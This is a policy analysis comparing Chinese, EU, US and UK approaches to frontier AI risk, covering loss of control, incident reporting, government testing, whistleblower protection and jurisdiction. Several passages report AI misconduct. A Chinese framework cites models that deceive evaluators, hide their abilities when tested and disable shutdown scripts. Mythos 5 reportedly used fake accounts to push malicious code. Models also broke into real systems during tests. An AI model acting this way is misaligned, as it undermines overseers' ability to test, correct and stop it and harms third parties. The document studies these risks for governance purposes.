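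Britain has no statutory definition of catastrophic AI risk, so AISI's research agenda is the best guide to what the British government wants to prevent. The agenda covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, crime, AI systems that act on their own, AI's influence over people, and ways to keep models under control. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on freedom of speech. Other British bodies, such as Ofcom and the data protection regulator, deal with most questions of content and rights.

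### Growth and technological lead

All four governments also want their AI industries to grow. In January 2025 Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The EU's AI Act lists support for innovation among its purposes, and the 2026 amendments gave companies more time to comply with some of its rules. On the day Britain renamed AISI, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

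In China the two aims often appear in the same document. One sentence of the 2026 framework calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and makes preventing safety risks the starting point and goal. Fortune (2025) reported that the government saw AI as a new source of growth and an important area of competition with the United States. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said he thought Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

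TC260 treats dependence on foreign technology as a safety problem. Its 2026 framework lists the risk that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. By that definition, helping Chinese companies replace American chips counts as a safety measure, even if doing so makes it easier to train a dangerous model.

Growth and safety can support each other, since a hospital is unlikely to buy an AI agent it can't stop. But they compete for officials' attention, and growth usually has the clearer targets. China's guidelines on AI agents, issued in May 2026, support a plan to raise adoption of smart devices and agents to 70% by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026). Security is one of the guidelines' four priorities. An official with a numerical target for adoption and none for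 preventing accidents will probably put adoption first.

### Loss of control in Chinese policy, 2024 to 2026

Chinese officials were writing about loss of control well before the AI agent incidents of 2026. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces the official English text, which says that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, calls this the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework.

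The second framework, in September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before doing these things. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Political and social order remained prominent alongside the newer concern for human survival. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering. According to China Daily, the framework also warned that AI could challenge the "traditional social order" by changing people's views on employment, childbirth and education.

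The May 2026 guidelines deal with agents already in use. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

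TC260 released the third framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), it worked with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. TC260 no longer treats loss of control as only a future risk. It writes that models pursuing a goal may go as far as "actively deceiving evaluators, concealing their real abilities and refusing users' instructions". The framework cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down and kept working by "modifying or disabling the shutdown script", and of others that recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.

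TC260 recognises that such behaviour casts doubt on safety tests and on people's ability to interrupt a model. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that people might be unable to predict or control. AISI's directors raised the same concerns with the British prime minister two months later.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning ministry, the NDRC, announced plans for safety standards and ethics rules covering AI's whole life cycle. These are part of the five-year plan that runs to 2030, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper. Wang also wanted developers to disclose risks promptly and to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. In principle, "whole life cycle" includes training and internal deployment, which the filing rules don't cover. But Wang gave no dates, thresholds or penalties.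 Sina reported that, at the same press conference, he also called for countries to develop safety standards together.

None of these texts gives officials a new power to stop a dangerous model:

| Date | Text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 and September 2025 | First and second frameworks | Voluntary guidance |
| May 2026 | Agent guidelines from the CAC, NDRC and industry ministry | Policy guidance; any penalty must come from other rules |
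| July 2026 | Xi's speech | Not law, but a strong signal to officials |
| September 2026 | Third framework | Voluntary guidance |
| November 2026 | Life-cycle standards | Planned; some could become mandatory |

Reuters writes that the agent guidelines "require" developers to improve their safeguards. A large company may experience them as requirements, since the CAC also controls its filings. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, sees them as rules for governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms that are testing and introducing agents.

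Voluntary texts can become more binding in China. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the third framework is "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The security standard for generative AI, which began as a technical document, developed in a similar way. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that in May TC260's working group on AI safety was discussing 16 more proposed national standards.

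For now, though, California has the more binding rule on deceptive models. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. TC260 describes the problem more fully but doesn't require anyone to report it.

Chinese experts also disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In November 2026, an expert group including staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent put crime, false information and failures of critical systems ahead of loss of control among present concerns (World Internet Conference, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*,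 2026). The group still wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the possible harm was widespread and hard to reverse.

### Can a content check become a check for catastrophic risk?

Some observers think China could deal with dangerous models quickly because it already reviews AI services before launch, an idea summed up in the title of Compliance Week's *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which a powerful Chinese model alarms officials, who then add a check for cyber capabilities to the pre-release review.

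The argument assumes that officials can use the existing approval process to stop a dangerous model, that current test methods can be extended to cover new dangers, and that the regulator has the expertise to judge the results. If all three assumptions are true, China needs to do little more than add questions to its tests.

#### The gate

China already reviews public chatbots before release, and companies are used to waiting for approval. Its rules on generative AI also prohibit content that endangers national security, so officials would probably not need a new law to hold back a public chatbot that wrote cyberattacks. They could review the few frontier models for longer and keep the current process for small chatbots. This would give China an advantage over a government that had to create a licensing system from nothing.

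However, Chinese officials timed the check to protect the public from harmful content. Content can't influence many people until a service launches, so a check just before launch is early enough. A model with dangerous abilities can do harm sooner, because thieves might steal it or it might escape from a test while its developer is still training it. To prevent that, the CAC would need to check models before internal deployment, which its filing rules don't provide for.

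#### The test methods

The content test, with its pass mark of 90%, measures how a model usually responds. A test for dangerous abilities has to measure the most a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to make it succeed. To test hacking ability, testers may need to build a simulated network, give the model tools and let it work for days.

An average score is also the wrong measure. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a well-defended network each time it tries, and that each attempt is independent. Testers who let it try ten times would see no success about 90% of the time:

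0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

An attacker who let it try 500 times would almost certainly get in:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.99

The testers might then report that the model failed every attempt, which would be accurate but badly misleading. The report would be even more misleading if the model recognised the test and held back. Adding questions about hacking to the existing bank would show whether the chatbot refuses to discuss hacking, but not what it could do without its safeguards.

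Testers who try to trick a chatbot into producing banned political content use many of the same tricks that would make it explain how to write malware. China's industry ministry is building a benchmark that includes such attacks and, like the security standard, covers 31 risks in five categories. But its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*), so dangerous capabilities have no dimension of their own.

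#### The regulator's expertise

China National Radio's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Areas* (2026) carried a September interview in which Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged to state television that experts still did not regularly test for contaminated training data or back doors in open-source components, or test the strength of models' safeguards. These tests are more basic than measuring whether an AI agent can attack a power grid.

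China has people who can do the harder work, but many are outside the CAC. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have assessed models for cyber offence, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to submit models, including coding models, for safety tests in the summer of 2026 and planned to publish the results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority had already tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking.

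The CAC could hire these experts or require developers to pass their tests. The United States did something similar when it gave the National Security Agency, rather than a consumer regulator, the job of judging models' hacking abilities. So expertise looks like the easiest of the three gaps to close. The test methods would take longer, and China's filing system would need new rules to cover internal use. The system would be a useful start on a check for catastrophic risk, but completing that check would take more than adding a few questions.

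### A model that passes every content test

A Chinese company could develop a chatbot that can also use a computer and answers all 1,000 sample questions acceptably. It would discuss Chinese history in ways the censors accept, refuse what it should refuse and not discriminate. But given the address of a hospital network, the same chatbot could find an unknown flaw, break in and lock the patients' records without further help.

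The model scores perfectly on the standard's measures, so the company can truthfully record "conforms" against every tested requirement, and officials who rely on those results have no reason to refuse the filing. TC260's third framework describes almost exactly this danger, including agents that decide on their own to attack a system while pursuing a legitimate task. However, it includes no test that the model must pass. A careful company might run one anyway, and an official who heard about the hacking could intervene informally, but neither would be acting because of the content tests.

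The model would attract more attention under texts that name cyberattacks as a danger. A signatory of the EU's code would have to assess its hacking abilities, and the NSA's classified tests exist to detect them. A different fault would concern a different set of governments:

| If the model ... | China's security standard | EU code | California's SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 | AISI's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
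| Harms the national image | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Discriminates against an ethnic group | Covered | Possibly, as a risk to fundamental rights | Not covered | Not covered | Not a focus |
| Breaks into networks unaided | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the harm could be large enough | Covered | Covered |
| Helps a novice make a pathogen | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the harm could be large enough | Not covered | Covered |
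| Resists being shut down | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the harm could be large enough | Not covered | Covered |

The table shows each text's purpose, but not how well anyone enforces it. AISI looks for three of the five faults and can't compel a developer to fix any of them, while the CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market for a fault that the other governments would ignore.

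## What regulators can find out: reports, tests and inspections

A regulator that looks for the right danger and has the power to stop it can still act too late if its process model, meaning its understanding of what it regulates, is wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX at any time. But Boeing had misled the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about MCAS, a new system that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, so they approved training that didn't mention it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the type only after the second crash.

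AI regulators learn about a model from what its developer chooses to publish, reports the developer must make by law, tests run by officials and disclosures by insiders. Developers have the most control over what they publish and the least over what their employees say.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an unusually detailed self-assessment. More than 60 pages cover *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The report also covers "Model 2", an unreleased system that Anthropic was using internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Readers learned about this system only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

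METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. METR did not examine the models or the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it removed nothing.

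Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

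Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes, which helps to explain METR's doubts. In either case, a dangerous model could produce much the same results as a safe one. The argument based on the models' limited abilities will also weaken as models improve, and the conclusion will then depend on the methods that METR doubts.

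METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI taking over AI research, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. For the August report, METR got much better access, including extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

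The public benefited less from the better access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. This commercial concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusions and few of the reasons for them. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could read it and keep it confidential.

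### What developers must report

Some laws require developers to report serious incidents whether or not they want to.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
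| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's parameters; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report |
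| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Attacks, faults and other events that do relatively serious harm to networks or data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector authority and police for critical infrastructure, provincial CAC office for most others |
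| US federal law | No duty specific to frontier AI | None | None |
| United Kingdom | No duty specific to frontier AI | None | None |

The EU deadlines come from the code, which is voluntary. A developer that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, must still report under Article 55 of the AI Act, but the only deadline there is "without undue delay". In Britain, a developer that leaks personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, but that duty would not apply to an incident such as its AI agent shutting down a port.

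Definitions of a reportable incident differ even more than the deadlines. If thieves copied a frontier model's parameters, a signatory of the EU's code would have to report the theft within five days, the limit for serious cybersecurity breaches according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP. California's and New York's laws would require a report only if the theft resulted in death or injury. China's measures would cover the theft if it did enough harm.

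None of these rules treats a dangerous ability as an incident in itself. A developer could discover that its model can design a pathogen and not have to report an incident, as long as the model hasn't hurt anyone or deceived its developer. Other duties may reveal the ability, but on slower schedules.

#### When the clock starts

The EU's deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company becomes aware of it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). California's deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has.

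An incident can go undiscovered for much longer than any of the deadlines. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into other organisations' real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a subsequent search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

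If the January incident had been reportable, New York's 72-hour reporting period would have begun about seven months after the event. Anthropic found the incident because an outside evaluator needed records, which is a good argument for letting regulators ask for records even when no company has reported a problem.

By then some of the evidence may be gone. The European Commission warns that early signs of an incident are often scattered or overwritten before a developer notices anything, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It therefore wants developers to keep records continuously. Under the code, developers must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

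#### Quarterly summaries of internal use

Large developers must send California quarterly summaries about their internal deployment, and must send them to New York too from January 2027. These summaries are the most regular information that any of the four governments gets on the subject. But according to the text on CounselStack, California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to review incident reports, not the summaries. New York's law lets officials share the summaries with other government bodies, while California's provision on sharing mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

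The summaries also depend on what a company has promised to do. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a state could penalise Anthropic for failing to describe the risks of internal deployment, but would struggle to penalise it for how it handled them.

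The public will see very little of this material. Incident reports in California are exempt from public records requests, and even legislators may get redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual report, with anonymised totals, is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. It has also been hard to tell which companies have to report. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026), LawAI could identify only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, as frontier developers under the law, and only OpenAI as a large one.

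### What governments test themselves

Officials who test a model themselves don't have to rely on the developer's account of it, but they need skilled staff and enough access. The main testing bodies differ greatly in both.

| Body | Staff and money | Subjects | When it sees a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on safety | Systemic risks under the AI Act | Usually from release, but it can demand access |
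| CAISI (US) | A small team; up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Hacking, biological and other national security risks | Before release, by agreement |
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year in 2025 | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Before release, by agreement |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Part of a large institute under the industry ministry | Model safety, including coding models | When companies submit models |
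| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of existing institutions with no published budget | Research exchanges and representing China abroad | No regular access |

The EU has the strongest legal right of access but probably fewer experienced testers than Britain. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help evaluating systemic risks. In the United States, CAISI also tests Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without permission once they are released. The National Security Agency runs the classified hacking tests in the federal review, and outsiders don't know how many people or how much money it devotes to them.

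The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in 2025, brings together universities and institutes such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Foreign officials often treat it as China's counterpart to AISI, though its members do the testing, not the association itself. The industry ministry's planned safety benchmark should add to China's testing capacity. Chen reported in July 2026 that one of the ministry's research centres was recruiting companies and experts to help build the benchmark.

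A few weeks with a model may not be enough to find its limits. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it through a programming interface on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks. Drawing partly on information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A government tester with weaker tests and no such information could easily conclude that the model can do no more than those tests measure.

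Testers may also disagree about why a model behaves well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models had recognised that they were being tested. A regulator that wrongly credited better training might relax its controls while they were still needed.

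No testing body in the table routinely examines models while companies are using them internally, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and office space.

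A private nonprofit therefore probably knows more about internal deployment at Anthropic than any of the four governments does. It has no power over the company, and its access lasts only as long as Anthropic agrees to it. The EU's AI Office could learn similar things by demanding employee-level access, but it would first need a reason to ask about a particular model. Chinese officials can question a company privately at any stage, and outsiders would probably not hear about it.

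### What insiders can disclose

Employees can warn the authorities on the day a problem appears, before a report is due or a test begins. They also know about things that reporting forms don't cover, such as a manager ignoring an alarming result. But they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs, their shares in the company or their right to live in the country.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and if an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office has an encrypted online channel that accepts anonymous reports. But the directive covers breaches of law, so an engineer worried about a danger that the Act doesn't clearly prohibit may not know whether the directive protects them.

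California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in the sales department who finds the same evidence must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected violations of the law.

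New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general law protects workers, including many contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. At the federal level, employees can tell the Securities and Exchange Commission if a company misleads investors, but this helps only when the danger is also a financial matter. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would directly protect people who report AI dangers.

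British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety to their employer or, under stricter conditions, to an official body on a government list. In 2025 the list included the data protection regulator and Ofcom but not AISI. AISI would best understand a warning about a frontier model, but to be protected, a worker who took one there would have had to meet the even stricter conditions for disclosures to bodies not on the list.

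China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. The CAC also runs public complaint lines. These channels may work well for complaints that officials want to hear, but they offer little to an engineer who wants to report that officials are ignoring a danger. An engineer who took that complaint to a foreign journalist could be prosecuted for revealing secrets.

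Joe Benton resigned from Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he warned that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and announced that he would join METR. His warning is useful evidence about pressure inside the industry, but a regulator considering whether to restrict a particular model would need something more specific, such as a dated test result.

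### Three months of internal use

Suppose a test during training shows on day 0 that a model can break into well-defended networks unaided. Its developer starts using the model internally on day 10, gives it to trusted partners on day 86 and releases it to the public on day 100. The developer is a large American company that has signed the EU's code, uses enough training compute to exceed every threshold and joins every voluntary scheme. All the state laws are in force, and the model causes no incidents. For China, suppose a Chinese company follows the same schedule with a public chatbot.

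| Government | Learns that the model exists | Learns of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Before day 0 | Between day 100 and day 121, or around day 10 on a broad reading of the Act |
| California and New York | Between day 10 and day 100 | At the same time, if the summary mentions it |
| US federal government | Day 56 | Soon after day 56 |
| United Kingdom | Around day 86 | Soon after day 86 |
| China | When the company applies for a filing, before day 100 | Possibly never |

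The European Commission learns about the model first because the developer must notify it when the training run is going to pass 10^25 operations. The notification doesn't have to mention an ability that nobody has discovered yet. The full risk report is due at release, or up to 15 business days later (day 121) if the company sends an interim report. If internal use counts as placing the model on the market, as a recital to the AI Act suggests, the full report would be due around day 10.

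How soon officials in the two states learn of the ability depends on where day 10 falls in the reporting cycle. They could learn of it almost at once if a summary is due in the following week, or wait three months if the company has just sent one.

The federal review gives officials up to 30 days before the trusted partners get access:

86 − 30 = day 56

AISI has no fixed date for receiving the model, so the table assumes that it gets access at the same time as the trusted partners. If the company declined both voluntary schemes, the US and UK governments might learn of the model's hacking ability only from what the company published on day 100. Chinese officials might never learn of it, because the tests required for a filing don't cover hacking.

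Regulators would find out sooner if there were an incident. If the model deceived its developer on day 40 to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk, and staff noticed that day, the developer would have to tell New York by day 43 and California by day 55. An engineer could alert the AI Office even earlier, through its anonymous channel on day 1. Otherwise, for most of the three months in which thieves might steal the model or it might escape, only the developer's own staff would be certain to know what it could do.

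## Reach across borders: one developer under several national regulators

A frontier developer may have its headquarters in California, rent computers in Texas and Norway, and sell access to its model in more than a hundred countries. Any of those countries can pass a law on frontier AI, but it can enforce the law only if it controls something the developer needs.

### Firm, market and inputs

A government's authority over a developer can rest on three kinds of connection:

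- *The firm*: the company, its managers or its staff are in the country, so officials can summon them, search their offices and seize their property.
- *The market*: the company offers its model to people in the country, so officials can set conditions, impose fines and, as a last resort, block the model.
- *The inputs*: the company needs chips, machines or technology from the country, so officials can cut off the supply even if it has no office or customers there.

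| | Firm | Market | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers | Federal purchasing, consumer law | Advanced chips, wherever they are |
| European Union | Few, chiefly Mistral AI | AI Act | Chipmaking machines, through the Dutch government |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Data protection, online safety and competition law | Little |
| China | Most of the other leading developers | Filing, blocking of foreign services | Critical minerals, and its own AI technology |

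The United States relies mainly on its control over firms and inputs to regulate across borders, and the EU relies almost entirely on access to its market. China directs its own firms and controls access to its public. Britain has the least reach of the four. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that Britain's international leverage is limited because it cannot influence AI companies as directly as the United States, shape markets as the EU does or match the size of China's economy.

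### What counts as offering a model

Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret this broadly. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), even uploading a free model to a public repository can count as placing it on the EU market. A company in Beijing that publishes its model on a global website could therefore have duties under the Act even if it has no paying customers in Europe.

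The Act reaches further for AI systems than for models. If an Indian firm used a chatbot in Mumbai to screen job applicants for a Dutch employer, the Act would cover the firm's system because the employer would use its output in the EU. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, but if the Indian firm sold its system in the EU, the guidelines would normally treat the American company that supplied the underlying model as a provider too. The American company could avoid this by clearly excluding the EU when it supplied the model. The Indian firm would then become the model's provider and have to document a training process it knew little about.

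Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it places a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A resignation could warn officials early, but the representative works for the provider and may see only what the provider chooses to send. Appointing a representative also doesn't give the EU any of the provider's assets to seize.

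China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* cover services offered "to the public within the territory", in Lexis China's translation. Under Article 20, the authorities can take technical measures against a foreign service that doesn't comply. Ashurst, a law firm, expects them to restrict or block access. The government can do this without the company's cooperation because it already filters foreign websites. American developers have mostly stayed out of China anyway. OpenAI began blocking mainland Chinese users of its API in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies in September 2025.

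### An American developer selling in the EU and Britain

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it in the EU and Britain. It has signed the EU's code of practice.

| Stage | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | California requires a published safety framework | The Commission must receive notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | No demand |
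| Internal use | California, and New York from January 2027, require quarterly risk summaries | Duties may apply if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU | No demand |
| Before release | Federal agencies may ask to test the model | The company must appoint a representative and prepare documentation | AISI may ask to test the model |
| Release | California requires a report on the model | The AI Office expects a risk report | No demand specific to frontier AI |
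| After release | States require incident reports; the Commerce Department can impose export controls | The Commission can demand information and access, restrict the model and impose fines | Regulators can act under data protection, online safety or competition law |

The EU's authority is least certain before release. Freshfields notes that the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its first large training run, but Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that during training it has to do little more than notify the Commission.

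Most of these demands add work without contradicting each other, but demands for access to a model could conflict seriously with export controls. The Commission can demand a model's parameters for testing and fine a company that refuses. If the US Commerce Department had put the model under export controls, giving those parameters to European officials could require an American licence. A developer without a licence would have to break one of the two laws or persuade either side to back down. Withdrawing the model from the EU would stop further sales there, but might not end an investigation into what the company had already done.

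### The Fable and Mythos shutdown, seen from Europe

In June 2026 the US government showed how much its authority over American firms affects people in other countries. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. Fable had launched three days earlier, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026).

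Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that businesses might also have to check software that used the models indirectly. For instance, an American company could have broken the rule if a foreign employee used its sales software and that software sent requests to Fable.

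Some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to an earlier preview of Mythos kept it through the shutdown, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off (Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government over access for other domestic and foreign partners.

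ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos 5 until September, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) notes that this was three months after the first selected partners. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. Britain's AISI, which has no legal right to any model, had helped test Fable's safeguards before Fable launched.

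The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act and the Commission's power to demand access began only on 2 August. But a model available only to selected American organisations may not be on the EU market, in which case the Act's duties wouldn't apply to it. The Commission would have a better argument for applying the Act to Mythos 5, because Anthropic says it shares an underlying model with Fable 5, which Europeans can buy.

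The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Although an EU regulator can require a safer version of an American model, it can't make the US government allow the export.

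### A Chinese developer releasing an open-weight model

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, publishes its parameters worldwide and uses it to run a chatbot in China.

*Training.* The company might rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre. Since 19 November 2026, supplying the chips for such an arrangement can require an American licence, even if they are already abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. One Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units:

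12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Running at full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need about 11 weeks to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 2 × 10^26. The rule could therefore make it hard for the company to train this model on rented American chips without a licence. It applies whether or not the model is safe, but it wouldn't affect training on Huawei's chips in China. The AI Act, by contrast, would require the company to notify the Commission of the model if it planned to place it on the EU market.

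If a company uses a model only internally, China's filing rules don't apply, though officials could still intervene informally. The EU would have a claim only if the company used the model to serve people there or in a way that affected their rights. American and British officials could ask for access but would have no practical way to require it.

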